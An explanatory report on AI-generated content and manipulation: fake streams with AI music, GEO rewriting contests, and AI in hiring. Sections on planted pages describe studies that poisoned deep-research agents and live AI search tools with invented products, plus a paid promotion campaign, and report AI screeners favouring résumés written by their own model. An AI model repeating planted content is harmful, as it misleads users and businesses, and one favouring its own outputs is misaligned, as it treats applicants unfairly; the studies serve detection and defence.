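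AI music generators help engagement farmers avoid detection by supplying enough songs to spread fake plays thinly. A streaming service would notice 25 million fake plays of one unknown song, but spread over 100,000 songs, they come to only 250 each. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service now receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that such tracks made up more than half of all uploads at their peak in June 2026.

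Few people listen to AI tracks on Deezer, where they account for 1 to 3 percent of streams, partly because the company keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In a September filing, Deezer (2025) had put AI tracks at about 0.5 percent of streams, with up to 70 percent of those fraudulent.

Deezer judged 8 percent of all its streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had already reached 3 percent of streams that year, they could explain at most about a third of the fraud. Most fake plays therefore went to other music, and a ban on AI tracks would leave most of the problem in place. Deezer removes all the fraudulent streams it detects before it divides royalties. Had it left them in, honest musicians would have lost 8 percent of theirs. Deezer also sells its AI detector to other companies, which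 gives it a reason to stress AI's role in fraud.

Deezer said in July 2026 that it would start deleting AI tracks that farmers use for fraud, along with any that nobody had streamed for six months. In October Spotify announced that it had stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks of spam and slop and had deleted more than 75 million, according to *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that the 50 million may still be on the service and that Spotify gave no period for the 75 million. Spotify had already reported deleting more than 75 million when it introduced its spam filter, so the October figure may repeat that total. Still, 75 million is very large beside a catalogue that MusicRadar puts at about 100 million songs. Neither Spotify figure shows how much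 money farmers received before the tracks came down.

Losses like this can also happen without cheating. If people really chose to play AI songs 25 million times, other musicians would earn the same 0.8 cents a play, but the money would have gone to a competitor with an audience.

### Creators who follow the rules

Engagement farmers also raise the amount of work it takes to be seen. Suppose 1,000 creators each post one video a day and split 10 million views, or 10,000 each. If they all post twice a day, each still gets 10,000 views but does twice the work. Anyone who goes back to one video a day gets fewer views. A person filming in their kitchen can't keep up with a farmer whose software makes a hundred videos a day.

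Many creators complain of burnout, and this pressure is a plausible cause. It is hard to say how much ranking contributes, because creators also have irregular incomes and often face abuse from strangers. Frequent rule changes add to the strain. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's 2018 change was the final straw after years of shifting policies.

Platforms' attempts to remove engagement farmers also hurt some creators who aren't farming. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and nearly 5 billion views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. YouTube allows AI-generated videos but pays only for those that meet its rules, as McClure (2026) explains in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. People who make videos without appearing in them complain that the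 crackdown penalises them too, Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*.

Their complaints, like those of the websites that Google demoted, are hard to check from outside. But the mistake is easy to imagine, because narration over stock footage is a cheap format for farmers and also a normal one for a shy historian. A visible presenter doesn't reliably indicate human work either. AI generates both the scripts and the lifelike host of the channel Chloe VS History, and viewers easily mistake her for a real person. A rule that favoured visible presenters would therefore favour her over the historian. YouTube is also testing surveys that ask viewers to help flag slop, which could catch carelessly made videos or ones that are simply unfashionable.

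Deezer publishes error rates for its detector, which few platforms do. It says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If human musicians upload about 90,000 tracks a day, as many as AI tools do, that means up to 9 wrong flags a day, or about 3,300 a year. Each one could remove a musician from recommendations. Listeners couldn't do better, since 97 percent of people in a survey Deezer commissioned failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. People who openly make music with AI also lose their place in recommendations, even though at least 15 percent of the streams of AI tracks were not fraudulent.

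### Would it happen without farmers?

Critics of the platforms argue that the harm comes from the companies' choice of ranking goal, and that blaming engagement farmers distracts from this. They say a feed that ranks by replies and watch time will promote angry and compulsive posts even if everyone posts sincerely.

Experiments that change the ranking support much of this. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for each person and reordered them by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and happier than the ten Twitter had chosen, though the researchers had only reordered existing tweets and had not removed any engagement farmers. Facebook tried reducing the weight its ranking gave to a post's predicted reshares and comments further down the chain of sharing. In early tests on posts about health and civic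 matters, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020.

Facebook's staff then proposed extending it. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking formula, and that the company has a team to limit the damage. Both accounts can be true, but only Facebook could choose the formula. A company's own interests limit how hard it works on the problem, as with Google's market power in search.

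Other experiments suggest that ranking affects people's attitudes less. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which tested the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking over two weeks to three months. It found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other political side.

Neither kind of experiment can show how ranking affects what people make. If researchers change the feeds of a few thousand users, a Polish party still faces the old formula everywhere else and has no reason to post differently. The people whose tweets appeared in the Twitter audit had spent years learning what Twitter rewarded, which may have made even the chronological feed angrier. To measure ranking's effect on what people make, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country and track what its publishers and parties post. Facebook applied its reshare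 change more widely in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it may have the data to do this.

A better ranking goal would attract farmers too, and it could create new problems. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less hostile, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

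The objection fits royalty fraud least well. Fake plays don't depend on what a feed promotes, so a music service could rank songs perfectly and still lose money to bots. But the service does choose to pay by the play, which is why fake plays can earn money.

Platforms also have their own interest in AI video. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes social media companies as encouraging people to use AI while trying to stem the resulting flood. Koebler suspects that these companies expect AI to generate most online content within five years and people to want it by then. A company that expects this has good reason to remove AI videos that drive users away, but much less reason to remove those that merely waste their time.

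## When AI answers questions and AI writes the sources

Companies now use language models to answer people's questions, and website owners use them to write the pages that those answers draw on. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that AI systems that answer questions cite or recommend it. Researchers have simulated many people doing this at once over repeated rounds, but the simulations include no readers who could be misled. The evidence from live systems is newer, and much of it comes from researchers who planted the misleading pages themselves.

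### How an AI search tool picks its sources

When someone asks a question, an AI search tool first decides whether to search the web or to answer from what its language model learned in training. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries and collects candidate pages. Another program ranks these pages again and passes the top few to the language model, which writes an answer and links to some of them. The reader sees the finished answer before any of the pages behind it.

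Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies of GEO and wrote a page's chance of a citation as a product:

chance of a citation = chance that the tool searches × chance that it then retrieves the page × chance that it cites a page it has retrieved

Suppose the tool runs a search for 40 percent of questions, retrieves a given page in 10 percent of those searches and cites it half the time. The page then appears in 2 percent of answers. A consultant who raises the citation rate from 50 to 70 percent can advertise a 40 percent improvement, but the page appears in only 2.8 percent of answers.

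The industry's best-known claim, a gain of up to 40 percent, has this weakness. It comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term GEO. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave a language model the top five Google results, rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to text that came earlier. The most successful rewrite raised the average share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, while keyword stuffing, an old trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent. The model was always given the page, so the experiment tested only the last of the three chances. In SAGEO Arena, a later test that included the search, rewriting a page's text cut its appearances in the top 20 by about 9 percent and its final citations by about 6 percent.

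There is even less evidence that GEO brings visitors. On one website that Martinez describes, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners optimized some pages, but visits to the pages they left alone rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew.

A good position in ordinary search doesn't guarantee a citation either. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which 53 percent of the sites in Google's AI Overviews, the answers above its search results, were not among the first ten ordinary results.

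Some citations go to the companies that run the tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search tools. Wenxin, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24.4 percent of its citations from Baidu's own sites, almost 14 times the share those sites received from the other tools. Google's AI Mode has taken up to about a fifth of its citations from Google's own properties, according to tracking data in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. A tool may index its owner's sites best, but independent websites lose those citations whether or not anyone is manipulating the answers.

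### Gains that vanish when everyone copies them

Martinez treats C-SEO Bench, which Puerto and colleagues published in 2025, as the main corrective to general recipes for GEO. It covered about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents in six subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, and luck alone would produce about 2.7 if each combination had a 5 percent chance of a false positive. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads had more effect than most rewriting. Any gains shrank as more competing pages adopted the method.

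Suppose five pages each have a 20 percent share of an answer, and a trick multiplies the weight of any page that uses it by 1.4.

| Pages using the trick | Share of each page that uses it | Share of each page that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not applicable | 20.0% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | not applicable |

The first page to adopt the trick gains 5.9 points. Once all five adopt it, they are back where they started. But the last page to adopt it still gains 4.8 points, so the pressure to adopt barely weakens as the benefit disappears. A page that refuses while the other four adopt loses about a quarter of its share.

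If each page also loses the equivalent of 2 points by using the trick, every page is still better off using it, whatever the others do, and all five end up with 18 instead of 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nestaas and colleagues found one in the manipulation of AI search, where each seller gains by manipulating but everyone loses when all of them do. In their tests on commercial systems, manipulation raised the rate at which one tool recommended an invented camera from 34 to 59 percent, although the products have changed since. Ordinary GEO fits the dilemma less well, because most of the methods in C-SEO Bench did not help even the first adopter.

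Hu (2025) modelled the same choice as an endlessly repeated game, in which sellers might hold back for fear of retaliation. In the example above, a page that cheats alone earns 23.9 points once, after subtracting the cost. If the other pages respond by cheating from then on, it earns 18 in every later round instead of 20. Holding back is more profitable only if the owner values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one. An established shop might value it that much, but a spammer who plans to abandon a site within a month won't. Retaliation is also harder on the web than in the model, since sellers often can't tell who has cheated.

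Readers make no choices in this game. If pages cheat by making unsupported claims, readers get a worse answer when one page cheats and an even worse one when all five do.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

People copy whatever did well last time, so the pages that compete for citations keep changing. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this process over 20 rounds in *CHASE*. They used small AI models from three companies to rank pages, rewrite them and judge their quality, partly because AI judges tend to favour text from their own model.

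The simulation began with 120 queries, 20 in each of six subject areas, and five to ten competing pages for each query. In every round, the ranking model ranked each query's pages five times, with the pages presented in a different order each time to average out the effect of that order. A statistical program then compared the top tenth of pages with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, readability and the number of named sources, and picked the five that best distinguished the two groups. The rewriting model changed about 29 percent of the lower-ranked pages to bring those features closer to the top group's average, under instructions to preserve the facts. At the start and after every fifth round, the judge scored the pages from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

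Pages that copy the winners will come to resemble them, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the pages that resembled the winners most were still better. They used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if closeness to the winning profile matched quality perfectly and 0 if there were no connection. As a check, they also ran a version in three subject areas in which the rewriting model aimed at random features instead of the winners'.

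| Subject area | Correlation at the start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Change | Change with random rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | not tested |
| Books | 0.112 | 0.094 | −0.018 | not tested |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | not tested |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |

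The correlation was weak to begin with, and it fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068, or about half its starting value. If the scores followed bell curves, the page closer to the winning profile would have been the better of two pages about 55 percent of the time at the start and 52 percent at the end, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Average page quality mostly held steady, and it rose in shopping. The pages did not become much more alike. But the ranking signal became less reliable, as meta tags did before early search engines stopped trusting them. A writer who improved a page without copying the features of winning pages could expect less reward for it, although nobody had changed the ranking model.

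The random-rewriting check supports the idea that copying the winners caused the decline. In the three subjects it covered, the correlation fell by 0.072 on average when pages copied the winners and by 0.007 when they changed at random. But the random runs started from different values. In debate, the correlation began at 0.009 instead of 0.104, a gap larger than the whole decline in the main runs, so the results for any one subject are shaky. The quality scores are also imperfect, because they came from an AI judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of human readers.

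Rewriting also introduced false information. Another AI model checked 3,472 of the rewritten pages and found invented facts in 3.4 percent, despite the instructions. A page that never wins would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If the inventions occur at random, nearly a fifth of such pages would end up containing at least one invented fact.

The ranking model never adapted, and the simulated site owners got clearer information about what ranks well than real ones do. Gao and colleagues call the setup a controlled stress test and draw no conclusions about what happens after round 20.

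### A platform that adapts

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) let both the supplier and the platform adapt. In each round, a supplier looks at the platform's current defence and uses an AI tool to rewrite its pages to win more citations. The platform sees each page before and after the rewrite, but not the supplier's instructions to the tool, and updates its defence from what it can infer.

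In a five-round simulation with shopping questions, the platform used a common defence that adds warnings about suspicious pages, but it recovered less and less of the visibility that manipulation had gained. The early rewrites were mild, but the pages soon became worse than the originals as unsupported claims accumulated. The answers became worse than they would have been without any manipulation.

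Xu and colleagues also worked out when a platform would choose to relax its penalty. Let α be the strength of the penalty on pages that look manipulated. Near zero, a penalty removes about αB − ½Qα² of the manipulators' visibility, where B is the effect of the first small amount of penalty and Q is how quickly that effect wears off. The penalty also pushes down good pages that look manipulated, at a cost of μβρσ₁σ₂ for each unit of α, and a heavy-handed defence has other costs of ½γα². The platform does best where a little more penalty would gain exactly as much as it costs:

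α* = max[0, (B − μβρσ₁σ₂) / (Q + γ)]

Here ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and the amount of manipulation in it, and σ₁ and σ₂ are how widely quality and manipulation vary. β is how strongly the AI tool favours quality, and μ is how much weight the platform puts on not demoting good pages. If B is 0.6 and both μβσ₁σ₂ and Q + γ equal 1, the best penalty is 0.6 when quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, 0.3 when their correlation is 0.3, and zero when it is 0.6 or more.

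Higher-quality pages could easily be more manipulated. The owners of good pages hire consultants too, and Xu and colleagues show that a supplier may prefer to manipulate its best pages because they already win the most citations. In the credit-score model of Milli and colleagues, an institution responds to gaming by raising its threshold, which hurts deserving applicants. In the model here, the platform instead gives up on penalizing manipulation, which hurts readers and the sites that don't manipulate. A platform that cared less about demoting good pages would have a smaller μ and keep its penalty high, so its mistakes would hurt honest sites, as the owners of HouseFresh and Test Coches believe happened to them.

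The formula is an approximation for weak penalties, and it assumes that everything else stays the same as ρ rises.

### Rewarding facts that someone can check

The platform's penalty discourages suppliers from looking manipulative but gives them no reason to write anything useful, so Xu and colleagues added a reward. An AI model compares each rewritten page with its earlier version and counts the facts that the earlier version supports and the new one makes easier to find. Each fact earns credit, up to a limit. The platform subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score, then decides the order in which the answering model reads the pages, without removing any.

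In their example, a page about earbuds brings forward three facts: the 8-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. Calling the earbuds "expert-recommended" doesn't count, because nothing in the earlier version supports it. If each fact lowered the page's suspicion score by 0.1, a score of 0.5 would drop to 0.2.

The researchers compared the reward scheme with three other defences, using three sets of questions and three AI models to write the answers. They scored each defence by adding two percentages: the cut it made in the rewritten pages' visibility, and the change in those pages' visibility compared with a world without manipulation. The reward scheme had the highest total in all nine combinations of question set and model. Its lead over the best rival averaged 12.1 points and ranged from 2.2 to 24.1.

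That total is hard to interpret. The table's figures are worked backwards from the published percentages for shopping questions with one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pages' visibility without manipulation is set at 100.

| Defence | Rewritten pages' visibility if the platform did nothing | Visibility with the defence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model | 101 | 98 | 0.7 |
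| Removing suspicious pages | 99 | 49 | −0.6 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | 99 | 100 | −1.0 |
| Rewarding checkable facts | 119 | 102 | 16.6 |

Under the three rival defences, rewriting gained the supplier almost nothing even before the platform acted. The two percentages then cancel out, so a defence that halves a page's visibility scores about the same as one that does nothing. The reward scheme scores well because its rewrites would have earned 19 percent more visibility and the platform took most of that back. Whether this is good for readers depends on whether the rewrites are better pages. An AI judge rated them slightly higher on average, at 0.760 against 0.724 to 0.741 for the rivals. It also rated the answers very slightly higher, at 0.520 against 0.506 to 0.515.

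The score treats readers' and the platform's interests as the same. It also leaves out sites that never rewrote anything. If total visibility in an answer is roughly fixed, those sites do best when the platform removes manipulated pages, which is one of the options that score near zero.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether suppliers could cheat the reward. When they told the supplier exactly how the reward worked, the score fell but stayed far above that of the warning defence. Suppliers could do more damage if the platform checked facts against other websites, because an attacker can create a website that supports its own inventions. The platform therefore checks facts only against the page's earlier version. As a result, a false claim that was there from the start can still earn credit, while a new page earns none, however accurate it is, which puts careful newcomers at a disadvantage.

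The penalty is still necessary. Without it, suppliers collected the reward and went on manipulating, and the score turned negative.

Such a contest may never settle. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models pages and answers as points in space. The AI tool blends the few pages nearest the question with what its model already knows. Publishers move their pages closer to the answer to win the citation, but face a penalty that grows as they drift from what they first wanted to write. In ordinary search, publishers compete to match a question that stays fixed, but here the answer moves whenever they move their pages. Dekel and colleagues proved that publishers can keep adjusting their pages forever if the tool uses only the nearest pages, as most do, or gives the whole citation to the single closest one. Some designs guarantee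 that publishers eventually stop, but in simulations these did not always serve readers and publishers best, and sometimes did much worse.

### A rule that is hard to enforce

Google extended its spam policies to AI-written answers in May 2026, following a BBC investigation, according to Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026). The BBC had found that misleading pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other companies' chatbots. A spam update in June enforced the wider policy. According to Search Engine Journal, Google hadn't said whether it would rely on a dedicated update or on its existing spam system and manual reviews. It is also unclear where Google draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one.

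*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) shows why enforcement will be difficult. It studied AI agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. For many topics, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit discussions. To avoid putting anything false on the live web, the researchers inserted a short recommendation for an invented product or business into the search results before they reached the agent. In three open-source agents, the invented name appeared in 38 to 51 percent of reports for which the agent had retrieved the altered page, and in 22 to 37 percent of all reports. The researchers could not test the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google in this way.

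A page's owner can do little about a stranger's comment, and a business that loses its place to a made-up competitor may never find out. Search Engine Journal points out that no dashboard shows site owners whether an AI answer cited their site.

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence:

- Blocking sites where anyone can post stops the attack, but it also throws away the experience of honest contributors. Reports lost only 0.04 points on a 5-point quality scale, although Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores barely register the value of first-hand accounts.
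- Screening each piece of text before the agent uses it could discard real customers' advice simply because it mentions a brand. Filters that look for unnatural writing had the problem backwards, since the planted text was more fluent than what people normally post. A strict filter would keep the advertisement and remove the person who writes clumsily.
- Checking the finished report failed because the planted text changed very little of it. A manipulated report looked more like the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on related questions looked like each other.

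The second of these defences repeats a mistake made with email, where filters trapped a small merchant's replies to his own customers. AI writing makes the mistake more likely, because bad writing no longer marks a text as spam.

### Planted pages in live search tools

Liu and colleagues tested ten real AI search tools in April 2026. They invented a concept that had no presence on the web, published articles about it through ordinary accounts on public sites, and asked the tools about it every day for a week. Eight of the tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search, cited the articles. DeepSeek and Qwen did not.

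An invented concept is the easiest case because no other page explains it. Only three tools cited the researchers' articles taking a position on an existing debate, and only three cited those on an invented product. Citing an article also didn't always affect the answer. After a tool first cited the articles on the invented concept, 63 percent of its later answers cited them again, but only 32 percent repeated a distinctive detail from them. For the articles on the debate and the product, fewer than 5 percent did.

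The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, and nine reached at least one tool. They deleted the original articles about the invented concept after 11 days, but four days later Doubao, a Chinese assistant owned by ByteDance, was still citing them. A false claim about a real person or firm could therefore persist in AI answers even if the site removed it promptly.

Where the researchers published mattered a great deal. On five obscure local topics, a single article on a site that AI tools already cited was often noticed sooner than a matching article elsewhere. In the most extreme comparison, none of the 40 articles on the researchers' own website was cited within a week. An honest expert with an independent website may face the same barrier, and the easiest way around it is to post on the large platforms that the tools already tend to cite.

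GEO is also cheap to buy. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote another invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts, and within another hour Doubao had cited one and repeated details from it. The accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses. A single purchase can't show how often such services work. An outsider normally couldn't tell that the post was paid for, because the answer links to the page without showing who paid for it. Liu and colleagues also surveyed English-language firms, whose advertised starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

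The same weakness affects recommendations for products people put on their skin. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

### Harm that people have reported

These experiments used live tools, but the researchers had made up harmless claims and knew the answers were false. Reports of harm to other people are fewer and harder to interpret.

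*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) recounts how Justin Elliott, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, came to fear that he had missed something major in a story he was finishing. He had found a fictional website for a real company and unreliable AI answers in Google search. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office. Elliott lost time and some peace of mind, and an ordinary reader might not have noticed anything wrong. The story doesn't establish that anyone built the website to influence AI answers, but a tool that repeats whatever it finds can mislead people even when no one is trying to game it.

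After Zhang and colleagues made a draft of their paper public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying to plant recommendations there, and some communities changed their moderation practices. Most Reddit moderators are unpaid, so volunteers now do some of the work of protecting the sources that commercial AI tools use. In a simulation of 460 supplement questions, a planted comment led an AI agent to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

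*Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, cites a March 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident database about manipulated recommendations that misled consumers in China. Such entries show that a problem has occurred, but not how common it is.

*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. Monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-made pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page sends an ad request when it loads and has space to sell, so advertisers may be paying to appear beside text that nobody checked. The number of such sites grew more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their traffic grew fourfold. The average site therefore drew fewer visits, which makes sense if each new site costs almost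 nothing to produce.

Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to competition over what chatbots recommend. The figures don't isolate that cause, since a content farm can earn advertising money from ordinary search or social media without any AI citing it. DoubleVerify also sells protection against bad ad placements, so it benefits when advertisers worry about them.

Measuring how often GEO misleads people would require a random sample of their real questions and the answers they received, and someone to check whether planted text changed those answers. The companies that run the tools keep those records private, so Liu and colleagues had to make up their own questions.

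## Job applications and student writing: when a signal stops informing

Employers and universities also judge strangers by what they write, and applicants and students now use AI to write much of it. Employers read cover letters to find out whether applicants understand the job, and teachers mark essays to find out what students have learned. This worked because writing took effort. AI removes most of that effort, so readers learn less about the author from a good letter or essay, even if nobody sets out to deceive.

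### Why effort informs

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that takes effort can reveal ability, provided that it takes able people less effort. A programmer who understands a job posting can write a specific reply in two minutes. One who doesn't might need half an hour to fake one convincingly, which is too long to spend on a small job.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are able, and 80 percent of the able ones send a tailored letter, compared with 20 percent of the others. An employer who picks at random among those who sent tailored letters gets an able worker 80 percent of the time. If AI lets everyone send one, the figure falls to 50 percent, the same as if nobody had. The average letter is better, but able applicants can no longer stand out by sending one. This can happen even if every letter is truthful, whereas meta tags lost their value because spammers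 filled them with false labels.

### Two minutes of writing

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for those jobs.

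A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job. Proposals nearly copied from an earlier one earned no points for tailoring. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the average worker spent about a minute and a half reading the posting and replying, and those who spent longer wrote higher-scoring proposals. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. High scorers who got the job were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

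In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. The tool's proposals scored 11.9 points on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and they scored lower when workers spent longer on them. By 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 more, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well.

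These changes don't show who lost work as a result, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how fast workers could do them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data, then simulated it without written proposals, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how often employers hired different workers in that simulation, compared with the market that had proposals. A worker's cost is roughly the lowest payment that would make the job worth doing.

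| Workers | All | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +14% | +39% |

Without proposals, employers relied more on price. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they found it harder to compete. Wages fell by 5 percent and workers' total gains by 4 percent. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. They could change how they hire, but on these figures they have little reason to.

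The 19 percent figure assumes a market in which writing carries no information. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the actual loss up to then was probably smaller. The raw data also don't clearly show that employers turned to price. The lowest bidder's share of awarded jobs fell from 24 percent before ChatGPT to 16 percent afterwards, but the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which makes any one bidder less likely to win.

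Experiments elsewhere have found smaller effects. Columbia Business School reports that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4 to 9 percent. In field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements came in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Writing help can also benefit employers by letting good applicants who write badly show what they can do. One experiment found that such help with résumés increased hiring.

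### More applicants for each job

AI also makes it easier to apply for more jobs. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026) summarises a report by the software company Workday, which found that the median filled job drew 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. In technology and media the number rose by 40 percent. Workday also found that 84 percent of job seekers had used AI tools in their search. A weak job market would also raise the number of applicants, so we can't attribute the whole increase to AI. The 30 percent increase in Burleigh (2026), *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, is relative to the years before the pandemic.

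Reading 69 applications at six minutes each takes almost seven hours. A large company can spread the price of screening software over thousands of hires, but a café owner who needs one cook has to read the pile, stop partway through or hire someone a friend recommends. Galdin and Silbert's simulation keeps the number of applications fixed, so it leaves out the burden of a larger pile, and small employers may lose more than it estimates.

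Employers have responded by automating more of the process, including interviews (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that AI interviews and automatic rejections are eroding job seekers' trust. In a survey by the employment software company Employment Hero, 44 percent of workers said an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports that the company's New Zealand manager partly blamed floods of unsuitable AI-generated applications. But 12 percent of workers had also applied for a job that seemed never to have existed, which applicants' use of AI can't explain.

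Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90 percent of recruiters in one study admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. A recruiter who did this once counts the same as one who does it weekly, so the figure is little help in estimating how many applicants lost a job this way.

### When AI reads the letters too

An applicant's choice of AI tool can affect their chances if the employer also uses AI to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several language models rewrite each one, and had the same models choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to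 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

The researchers reduced this bias by telling the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the preference for AI-written résumés over human ones by 17 to 63 percent.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examined a setting in which every applicant used AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. Two of the eleven were small models that people can run free on a laptop, and the screening models consistently marked their letters down. When the screening models judged letters alone, those written by Google's Gemini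 3.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 0.45 points above the norm, and those written by a free Llama model scored lowest, averaging 0.53 below.

The advantage shrank when the screeners could also read the candidate's CV. The best writer was then only 0.12 points ahead of the norm, while strong candidates' CVs scored 2.25 points higher than moderate candidates' CVs. Even so, when moderate candidates had the better writing tool and strong candidates had the worse one, up to about 2 in 25 strong candidates lost their place. The researchers defined "strong" by how closely a CV's text matched the job advertisement, which is a rough proxy for ability.

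Applicants can't easily solve this by choosing a particular model, because they rarely know which one the employer uses. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured letters it had written by 0.22 points when it was also given the CV, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. The safest strategy would be to write a separate letter with each popular model, but an employer accepts only one letter.

### Suspicion in the admissions office

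Human readers tend to mark AI writing down. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned AI, but by 2025 the commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56 percent of applicants. The share was 69 percent among international applicants and 39 percent among Americans.

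Application essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, applicants who had used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who had not. The gap was about 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for essay quality. They controlled for about 400 features of each application, but an unmeasured difference could still explain part of the gap.

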